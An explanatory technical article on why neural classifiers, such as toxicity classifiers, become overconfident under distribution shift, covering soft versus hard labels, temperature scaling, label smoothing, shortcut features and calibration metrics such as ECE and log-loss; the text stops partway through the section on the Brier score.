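# Overconfident classifiers under distribution shift, and whether calibration training helps

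## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "cat", or an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which output a number between 0 and 1 for each class that people read as a probability. The number for the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. People use confidence to make decisions. A website might automatically delete a comment labelled toxic when confidence is above 0.95 and pass the rest to a human moderator. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors when the obstacle detector's confidence is low.

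A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence over a set of inputs exceeds its accuracy on them. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the problem tends to get worse under distribution shift, when the inputs stop resembling the training data. One proposed remedy is to train the classifier to express uncertainty, but researchers disagree about whether this works. The question is hardest to settle for subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, politeness or safety, where competent people disagree without any of them necessarily being wrong.

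### From votes to probabilities

A toxicity classifier is one example. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three pools of raters rated 25,500 news-site comments for toxicity, meaning roughly rudeness or unreasonableness that would drive people out of a discussion. Each pool supplied five ratings per comment. Suppose we simplify the four-point scale to two classes, and three of a comment's five raters from one pool call it toxic.

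The network processes the text and computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Say the logits are 3 for toxic and 1 for not toxic. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, toxic gets 20.1/22.8, or 0.88, and not toxic gets 0.12. Only the differences between logits count: 103 and 101 would give the same result. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the classes that the designers chose, which leaves no slot for "none of these".

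Training then adjusts the network to lower a loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the training targets. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the target. There are several ways to turn the five votes into q. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual one for hate speech data, which is to take the majority vote and discard the rest. That gives a hard label, (1, 0), with all the probability on toxic. A soft label spreads the probability across the classes, most simply by using the vote shares, here (0.6, 0.4). These shares are the human label distribution for the comment, or at least a rough estimate of what a larger crowd would produce. With only five voters, the standard error on a share of 0.6 is about 0.22.

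With the hard label, the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 when the network assigns toxic a probability of 0.88, and 0.01 when it assigns 0.99. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the logits always lowers it slightly further. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at 0.99.

Another method applies the softmax to the vote counts. Khurana and colleagues use it because their datasets have few votes per item, and Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, note that it gives every class some probability. It lowers the majority class's probability from 1 to 0.993 for a 5–0 vote, but raises it from 0.6 to 0.73 for a 3–2 vote. Wright and Augenstein also test statistical models that estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes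 accordingly.

Hard labels do not necessarily produce overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true distribution of labels given the input. If 60% of all potential raters would call a certain kind of comment toxic, and each training label comes from one randomly chosen rater, then the best output over many such comments is still 0.6. Majority voting, however, removes disagreement before training starts. If raters vote independently, a majority of five calls such comments toxic 68% of the time, and a majority of a hundred does so about 97% of the time.

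### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be right. The definition applies to a set of predictions. Nobody can say of a single one whether it was calibrated in this sense.

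Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. Suppose half the comments in a test set are toxic, and a classifier labels every comment toxic with confidence 0.5. It is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists constant confidence equal to the accuracy among the degenerate cases of calibration. Accurate but poorly calibrated classifiers are common in practice. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5% for the ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet.

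For subjective tasks, the definition doesn't settle what Y is. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tests the majority vote as Y. It uses ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither, and considers an oracle that outputs the exact vote shares for each pair. The oracle's top class always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1.00, but its confidence is often far lower because people disagreed. Its expected calibration error is therefore 0.25, while an ordinary fine-tuned language model scored 0.14 (lower is better). The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which the probability of every class should equal the share of people who would choose it, for each input. That seems the right standard for a 3–2 toxicity vote, but checking it takes many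 votes per item, which few datasets have.

### Two ways to soften a classifier

Temperature scaling is the best-known form of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts the outputs of a finished classifier without retraining it. It divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2, the logits 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Practitioners choose T by minimising cross-entropy on held-out labelled data.

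Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number, T, preserves their order, and so does the exponential function. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that, among methods that apply a linear map to the logits, only temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the predicted class. It also shows that raising T always raises the entropy of the output, meaning that the probabilities become more evenly spread.

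How well a temperature works depends on the data used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under shift. The labels also matter. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to human label distributions, for nine combinations of model and dataset. The temperature fitted to human label distributions was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, so the hard-label fit left the classifiers overconfident relative to the human votes. The gap was far larger for language than for images. The design probably inflates that contrast, because the language items came from ChaosNLI, whose builders picked pairs on which people had already disagreed, and because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items.

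Label smoothing acts earlier, on the training targets. It mixes every hard label with the same small uniform distribution:

qₖ = (1 − ε)·1[k is the labelled class] + ε/C

where C is the number of classes, the bracket equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise, and ε is typically 0.1. For two classes the target (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05). Cross-entropy now has its minimum at a finite gap between the logits, about 2.9, and anything wider costs more. But a comment that all five raters called toxic and a comment that split them 3–2 receive the same target. Label smoothing is one kind of calibration training, or uncertainty-aware training, which covers any change to the targets or the loss meant to make the probabilities match reality. Training on soft labels from votes is another.

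### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in training and the one when the classifier is used. Different parts of the joint distribution can change.

The most common case in the literature is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule for labelling them does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photos of dogs on grass and tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog". For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses the example of film and book reviews, which share much the same words of praise but differ in nearly everything else. Moving a toxicity classifier from news comments to game chat causes the same kind of shift.

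Class frequencies can change while the examples within each class look the same as before, and this can make confidence scores badly wrong. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes a disease study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, whose results are then applied to the general population. Suppose a toxicity classifier is calibrated on data that are half toxic and gives a comment a 0.88 probability of being toxic. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the correct probability by Bayes' rule is 0.28.

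New annotators or new guidelines can change the labels without changing the inputs. Goyal and colleagues compared raters who identify as African American, raters who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identify as neither. Each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least a point on about 12% of comments. The differences ran in both directions, and some are due to chance, since any two groups of five raters will sometimes differ by a point. Still, 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those with no difference. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) treats each annotator as a separate domain. On sentiment labels with about 40% disagreement, a model that also received the annotator's age and background predicted the labels much better than one that pooled all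 annotators.

This shift is a problem for any method based on confidence. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that when only the labelling rule changes, the unlabelled images may look exactly as they did before, so no test on them alone can reveal the change. Likewise, if a platform changes its definition of toxicity, the classifier will output the same confidences as before, and only comments labelled under the new definition will show that those confidences are wrong.

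Finally, an input may belong to none of the classes. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog-and-cat classifier that is shown a fox. The classifier should reject the input, but a plain softmax must divide all its probability between dog and cat. Binary toxicity classifiers largely avoid this problem because "not toxic" covers everything else, but a classifier that sorts complaints by topic can receive one that fits none of its topics. Some authors use "semantic shift" only for unseen classes, while others use it for any change in the labelling rule. Below, "semantic out-of-distribution input" means an input outside every class.

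### What "better under shift" can mean

Suppose the toxicity classifier moves to game chat, where its accuracy drops from 90% to 75% but its average confidence stays at 0.93. It could improve in three ways. Its accuracy could recover to, say, 80%. Its confidence could fall to match the 75% accuracy, with the same errors. Or it could rank doubtful cases better, so that the errors gather among its least confident predictions. At 75% accuracy, 250 of 1,000 comments are misclassified. A moderator who checks 200 at random finds about 50 of the errors, while with good ranking the 200 least confident predictions might contain 150. Khurana and colleagues use ranking to let their classifier abstain on doubtful cases, and they measure how many cases it can still answer at a given accuracy. On subjective tasks, "doubtful" can mean that the classifier will probably get a case wrong or that people will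 probably dispute it.

These improvements can occur separately. Giving every comment a confidence of 0.75 would match the new accuracy exactly but provide no way to rank comments from most to least doubtful. In a two-class task, temperature scaling can improve only the match between confidence and accuracy. It shrinks every gap between logits in the same proportion, so the predicted classes and the ranking stay the same. With three or more classes, the ranking can change somewhat. Lower calibration error on shifted data therefore does not necessarily mean that accuracy or ranking has improved.

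There are three main views on what produces the gains. The first is that calibration training improves robustness, because a network discouraged from making near-certain predictions during training behaves better on unfamiliar data. The second is that annotators' disagreement is the right training target, because their votes show which items are ambiguous and uniform smoothing does not. Wright and Augenstein cite image-classifier experiments that Peterson and colleagues published in 2019 as evidence that such targets help on out-of-distribution data. The third is that robustness comes from pretraining, ensembles (several networks whose predictions are averaged) and broader data, and that the choice of target matters little by comparison.

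The views predict different results when three networks, trained respectively on smoothed labels, vote shares and plain hard labels, are tested on new texts rated by new people. If calibration training is enough, the smoothed-label and vote-share networks should both beat the hard-label one. If the votes matter, the vote-share network should also beat the smoothed-label one. If performance depends mostly on pretraining, ensembles and data, all three should perform about equally well, and a network with better pretraining should beat them whatever labels it was trained on.

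## Why training on hard labels produces overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Hard labels are one of several causes of overconfidence. A network trained on them can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, even after it classifies every training example correctly. Networks are also overconfident when the training set is small for the number of features, when an input lies far outside the range of the training data, or when they rely on a feature that no longer predicts the label. Changing the labels cannot remove all of these causes.

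### Hard labels have no finite optimum

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap z between the two logits. The probability of "toxic" is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic function. If the training target puts probability q on toxic, the cross-entropy loss is

L(z) = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(z)).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so most of the terms cancel when we differentiate the loss:

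dL/dz = −q(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − q)σ(z) = σ(z) − q.

Training moves z in the direction that lowers the loss. With a soft label of q = 0.7, the gradient is zero where σ(z) = 0.7, which means z = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Above that value the gradient becomes positive, so training lowers z. At z = 2, for example, the probability is 0.88 and the gradient is 0.88 − 0.7 = 0.18.

With a hard label, q = 1 and the gradient is σ(z) − 1 = −1/(1 + exp(z)). This is negative for every finite z, so training always pushes towards larger logits. The push weakens as z grows, with the gradient shrinking from −0.12 at z = 2 to −0.00005 at z = 10.

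Contradictory labels on similar comments still limit how large the logits get, because the network computes them all from the same weights. Logits can grow indefinitely only if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Large networks can usually reach such a setting, and majority voting makes this easier in subjective tasks.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out what happens next for linear classifiers, where z = w·x for a weight vector w. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of that vector widens every gap the right way and lowers the loss, whatever the current weights are. No finite weights can therefore be optimal. Under gradient descent,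 the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of the weights settles down, while their length keeps growing with the logarithm of t.

Once the direction of the weights has settled, further training changes few predicted classes and mainly raises confidence, including confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a new toxic comment gets z = −1, so the classifier labels it "not toxic" with confidence 0.73 and a loss of 1.31. If further training triples the weights without changing their direction, z becomes −3, confidence in the wrong answer rises to 0.95, and the loss rises to 3.05. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss on a validation set grows at least in proportion to log t if ŵ misclassifies even one of its examples.

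Their theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. They saw the same pattern in an ordinary convolutional network, which they trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Passes through the training data | Length of weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
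| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse. That is true of its predicted classes, but its confidence scores do get worse.

Guo and colleagues saw loss and error on test photographs diverge in the same way in their 110-layer ResNet. Both dropped when they cut the learning rate, but the loss then climbed during the rest of training while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration error also grew as they made networks deeper or wider. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Both findings fit the account of growing weights, although Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Batch normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling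 features, also made calibration worse, but they could not determine why.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked correctly and incorrectly classified test images separately. After the 150th pass through the data, the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the rise in test loss came entirely from the misclassified ones. The output probabilities became more concentrated on one class in both groups. Stopping earlier, at the point in training with the best calibration, gave a significantly higher test error.

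All of these experiments used test data from the training distribution. Under shift, more inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the same large weights apply to them. Large weights also mean that confidence drops only slightly when the evidence is weaker. A network with a typical logit gap of 10 can lose half of that gap on unfamiliar text and still have a confidence of 0.993.

Gaps of this size are realistic. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and about 0.9996 for a pretrained network fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. A high median doesn't prove overconfidence, because an accurate classifier can rightly be almost certain about most images. Still, if the classifier is calibrated, only one in 100,000 predictions made at a confidence of 0.99999 should be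 wrong. Modern networks also vary in how overconfident they are. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions.

### Overconfidence without memorisation

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that overconfidence does not come only from networks large enough to fit every label. The paper studies logistic regression under nearly ideal conditions. Each input x has d independent Gaussian features. The true probability of class 1 is σ(w*·x) for some weight vector w*, and each hard label is drawn at random with that probability, so the model has exactly the right form. The number of examples n is much larger than d, and the labels are random enough that no weight vector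 separates the two classes perfectly, so a finite optimum ŵ exists.

Even so, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level p between 0.5 and 1. If n and d both grow while d/n stays at a small fixed value, then

p − P(Y = 1 | predicted probability = p) ≈ Cₚ · d/n, with Cₚ > 0.

Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap, but its sign stays the same.

The gap comes from the errors in ŵ, which tends to be slightly too long and slightly off in direction. For example, suppose w* has length 1, and ŵ has length 1.06 and points 17 degrees away from it. The inputs that the fitted model gives a logit of 2, and so a probability of 0.88, have true logits that average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Because the logistic curve flattens as it rises, the inputs with lower true logits reduce the average probability more than those with higher ones raise it. The average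 true probability is about 0.85.

Bai and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features per image. The classifier was overconfident on the true labels and more overconfident on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, for which the classifier had exactly the right form.

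The theorem applies only to fits without regularisation, and penalising large weights generally shrinks the gap. It also assumes that the number of features grows with the number of examples. If the number of features is fixed and the number of examples grows, classical statistics predicts that the small remaining error is about as likely to be underconfidence as overconfidence. The result also does not hold for every model. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for the logistic function that makes the fitted classifier underconfident, though in their simulation this happened only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

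Softer labels should reduce overconfidence from this cause. If every target in this model were the exact probability σ(w*·x) instead of a random hard label, the gradient of the loss would be zero at w*, and the fit would recover w* exactly given enough examples to determine it. Vote shares from five raters are noisy estimates of these probabilities, so they should reduce the error in the weights but not eliminate it.

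### Certainty far from the training data

Another cause lies in the way many networks extrapolate. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) study networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the same units remain active, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

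f(x) = Vx + a.

V has one row for each class. The possible patterns of active units divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

By the theorem, if V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x there is a class whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as the scaling factor α goes to infinity.

The proof follows a straight line outward from the origin through x. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it eventually stays in a single region. In that region, each class's logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the two highest rates are exactly equal, which happens only for a negligible set of directions, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and all the others increases without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

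A two-class linear classifier without a constant term is the simplest case. An input with a logit of 2 gets a confidence of 0.88. Tripling every feature triples the logit to 6, and the confidence becomes 0.998. The confidence rises even if the tripled input is unlike anything in the training data, because it depends only on the input's distance from the decision boundary.

The training labels influence V and a, but the theorem's conclusion holds whatever values those take. If the linear classifier had learned from a soft target of 0.7 and assigned the original input a logit of 0.85, tripling the input would give a confidence of 0.93, and multiplying it by ten would give 0.9998. Soft labels can therefore increase the distance at which a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1, but they cannot prevent the confidence from getting that high. Temperature scaling has the same limitation. In this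 example, a temperature of 2 would only double the distance.

Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the theorem's condition about identical rows. The other condition, that inputs can grow without bound, matters more because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely.

Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up random-noise images before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers forced those values back into the range, each of the standard networks still had confidence above 95% on more than 98% of the images.

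Confidence on real but unfamiliar photographs was lower. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. The house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs are semantic out-of-distribution inputs, so the ideal output would be about 0.1 for each of the ten classes, and the network's confidence was still far too high. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't predict figures like these, so it seems to be at most part of the explanation.

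### Architectural remedies

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem completely. They tried adding noise images to the training data, adjusting the noise to provoke high confidence and training the network to give every class equal probability on these images. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but left it at 0.76 on CIFAR-100. Scaling up noise images could still raise confidence to 99.9%, though this generally took a larger factor than with ordinary training.

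Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single value of each weight with a Gaussian distribution and average the predictions over it. Doing this for the last layer alone is enough. If an input's logit then has mean m and standard deviation s, the probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to distance, so the ratio levels off. If the linear example has a standard deviation of 1 at the original input, the confidence there is 0.84 instead of 0.88. Tripling the input raises it to 0.94 instead of 0.998, and further scaling never takes it above 0.96.

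For two-class ReLU networks, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence far from the training data always has this kind of ceiling below 1. The decision boundary doesn't move, so accuracy doesn't suffer. But a ceiling of 0.96 is still far too high for an input unlike anything in the training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this weakness by adding to the logits a random component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the training data. The uncertainty then outgrows the mean, and far-away confidence falls to 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

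Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are linear in g(x), the features that enter the last layer. The extra logit is

w·g(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each feature separately and all the entries of w are positive. A square eventually outgrows anything linear. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can approach certainty as an input is scaled up, and that in ReLU networks the extra class eventually wins in almost every direction. Training the extra class takes an auxiliary set of out-of-distribution examples. How well it works on inputs close to the training data depends on those examples, because the theorems cover only distant ones.

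Such guarantees are useful when an input belongs to no class or comes from a broken sensor, but they help little with a toxicity classifier for game chat, where every message belongs to one of two classes.

### Transformers and normalised features

Hein's theorem doesn't directly apply to transformers, the type of network behind most current text classifiers. Their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities, so the logits are not piecewise linear. They also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector of features and divides by the standard deviation, so scaling the vector up beforehand has almost no effect on the result. As Rashid and colleagues point out, logits that a network computes from normalised features stay bounded, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation does not have this effect, because it uses averages from the training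 data, so a distant input stays distant.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks trained on squared loss. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network bounds the expected output for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs in ReLU-type networks. In small experiments, networks without layer normalisation continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. The paper also shows that parameter settings that fit the training data equally well need not share a common bound, so the guarantee depends on how gradient descent reaches its solution.

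Bounded logits can still be very large. A transformer's final feature vector often has 768 entries. If their standard deviation is 1, the vector's length is √768, or about 28. If the weight vectors of the two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the logit gap can reach almost 14, which gives a confidence above 0.999999. Continued training on hard labels lengthens the weights, which raises the bound. The squared loss in Ziomek and colleagues' theorem has a finite optimum, so their guarantee doesn't rule this out for a classifier trained with cross-entropy.

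Scaling is also a poor model of how text changes, because words come from a fixed vocabulary and a comment can't be multiplied by a constant. Extrapolation to infinity therefore probably explains little about a transformer's confident mistakes on game chat.

### Features that stop predicting the label

A more likely explanation is that the classifier relies on the wrong evidence. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) describes a spurious correlation as a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but changes under shift. Researchers often call a feature like this a shortcut if a network learns it easily. For example, when a classifier judges how two sentences are related, the number of words they share may predict the label in one dataset but not in another.

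For the toxicity classifier, the word "kill" could be such a feature. In news comments it might appear mostly in threats, so a network would learn to raise the toxic logit sharply whenever it sees the word. In game chat, "nice kill" is a compliment. The phrase contains only familiar words and is far from the edge of the input space, but the classifier may label it toxic with a confidence of 0.99.

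*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) demonstrates the effect with coloured handwritten digits that a classifier sorts into two groups. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% of the test cases. A network trained in the standard way classified mainly by colour and did worse than chance on the test set.

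In this set-up, a classifier can be well calibrated on the training distribution and still be badly overconfident on the test set. If the two training sets are equally large, a classifier that used only colour would be right 85% of the time in training and could assign each prediction a confidence of 0.85. On the test set it would assign the same confidence but be right 10% of the time. Fitting a temperature to held-out data from the training distribution would not change the confidence, because it already matches the accuracy on that data.

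In that example, colour is the better predictor during training, so using it makes sense. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that networks can rely on a shortcut even when a perfect feature is available. In its synthetic task, one feature always determines the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The trained model still relied on the shortcut and memorised the training examples where the shortcut failed. On new data, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

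The training loss in this experiment was around 10⁻⁹, so underfitting does not explain the result. A plausible explanation is that hard labels push the model to widen its logit gaps without limit. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gaps widen, even after every prediction is correct, so a feature that widens the gap on most examples can gain weight when the task no longer needs it.

In real text, a shortcut can cause errors even when it is rare. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment with film reviews in which certain actors' names were correlated with positive or negative labels. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite label. The effect was already significant at 0.1%, and the name influenced predictions even when it sometimes appeared with the opposite label in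 training.

High training accuracy may not show that a model will fail on rare types of input. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models trained with a strong confounder often classified every training example correctly, including the rare ones that contradicted it. Their test accuracy was nearly perfect on the common type of example but close to zero on the rare type. The models had memorised the rare training examples without learning anything that helped them classify new ones.

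These experiments measured accuracy. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also measured confidence, in language models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their confidence rarely fell below 60% and often far exceeded their accuracy, and the gap was larger on datasets built around shortcuts than on ordinary ones. The models are old, but the result is what we would expect if their confidence came from the shortcuts.

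Comparing several networks can expose a shortcut if they have learned different features, because their predictions will disagree when those features conflict. But *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) notes that there may be no disagreement if every network has learned the same shortcut.

Soft labels can help here only if they carry information about when the shortcut fails. If raters split over news comments that use "kill" as a joke, a network trained on their vote shares learns that the word is weak evidence of toxicity. Label smoothing adds no such information, because it lowers the target for jokes and real threats by the same amount. If raters agreed on every training comment that contained the word, their vote shares would be identical to hard labels, and the classifier would label "nice kill" toxic with the same confidence.

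## How overconfidence is measured

Measuring overconfidence requires a labelled test set. Suppose a two-class toxicity classifier labels 1,000 comments from the news site that supplied its training data. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 93%. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.70 and is right on 68%. On 1,000 messages from game chat, it gives 700 a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 75%. It gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.70 and is right on 55%. From news comments to game chat, accuracy falls from 83% to 69%, while average confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.875.

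### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort the test items into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it. In the example, the two points for news comments are just under the diagonal, and the two for game chat are far below it. A standard diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds, so a large gap may come from a few predictions. Baan and colleagues therefore plot the bin counts as well.

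Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of items in bin m, N is the total number of items, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. On the news comments, both bins have a gap of 0.02, so ECE is 0.02. On game chat, ECE is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.185.

ECE uses absolute values, so an underconfident classifier can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. Average confidence minus accuracy is positive if the classifier is overconfident on average and negative if it is underconfident. On game chat, this difference is 0.875 − 0.69 = 0.185, the same as the ECE, because the classifier is overconfident in both bins. If it were overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, the difference would be smaller than the ECE.

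Binning introduces two errors, which *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls binning bias and statistical bias. Binning bias arises because gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel inside a bin. Suppose half the items in a bin have a confidence of 0.92 and are always right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although each half is off by 0.08. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) cites an earlier result that any binned measure understates the true error when the test set is infinitely large.

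Statistical bias usually works in the opposite direction, because the accuracy in a bin varies by chance and the absolute value turns every chance deviation into a positive error. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences in the news example would have an average ECE of about 0.012, so the observed 0.02 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The 0.185 on game chat is far too large to be due to chance. The bias grows as bins get smaller. With ten bins and an accuracy of about 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of about 0.03 with 100 items per bin and about 0.10 with ten. Labelled data from a new setting are often scarce, and a small shifted test set can make a classifier look worse calibrated than a large test set from the original distribution, even when its calibration is the same on both.

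Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer items in each bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* finds that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the upward bias can differ between models, so comparing them may be unfair even with the same test set and bins. It proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends such corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests based on the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative on a finite dataset.

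### Log-loss and the Brier score

Log-loss, which doesn't require bins, is the average of −log p over the test items, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. It is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on test data. In the example, it rises from 0.41 on news comments to 0.77 on game chat. A classifier that assigned a probability of 0.5 to every item would score 0.69, so by this measure the toxicity classifier does worse than that on game chat, even though it is right 69% of the time.

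Log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A mistake made with 0.999 confidence adds 6.9 to the total loss, about as much as ten predictions made with 0.5 confidence, and the loss has no upper limit. A few wrongly labelled test items can therefore dominate the average.

The Brier score is less sensitive to such items. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each item it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the target over all classes:

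Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − qᵢₖ)²

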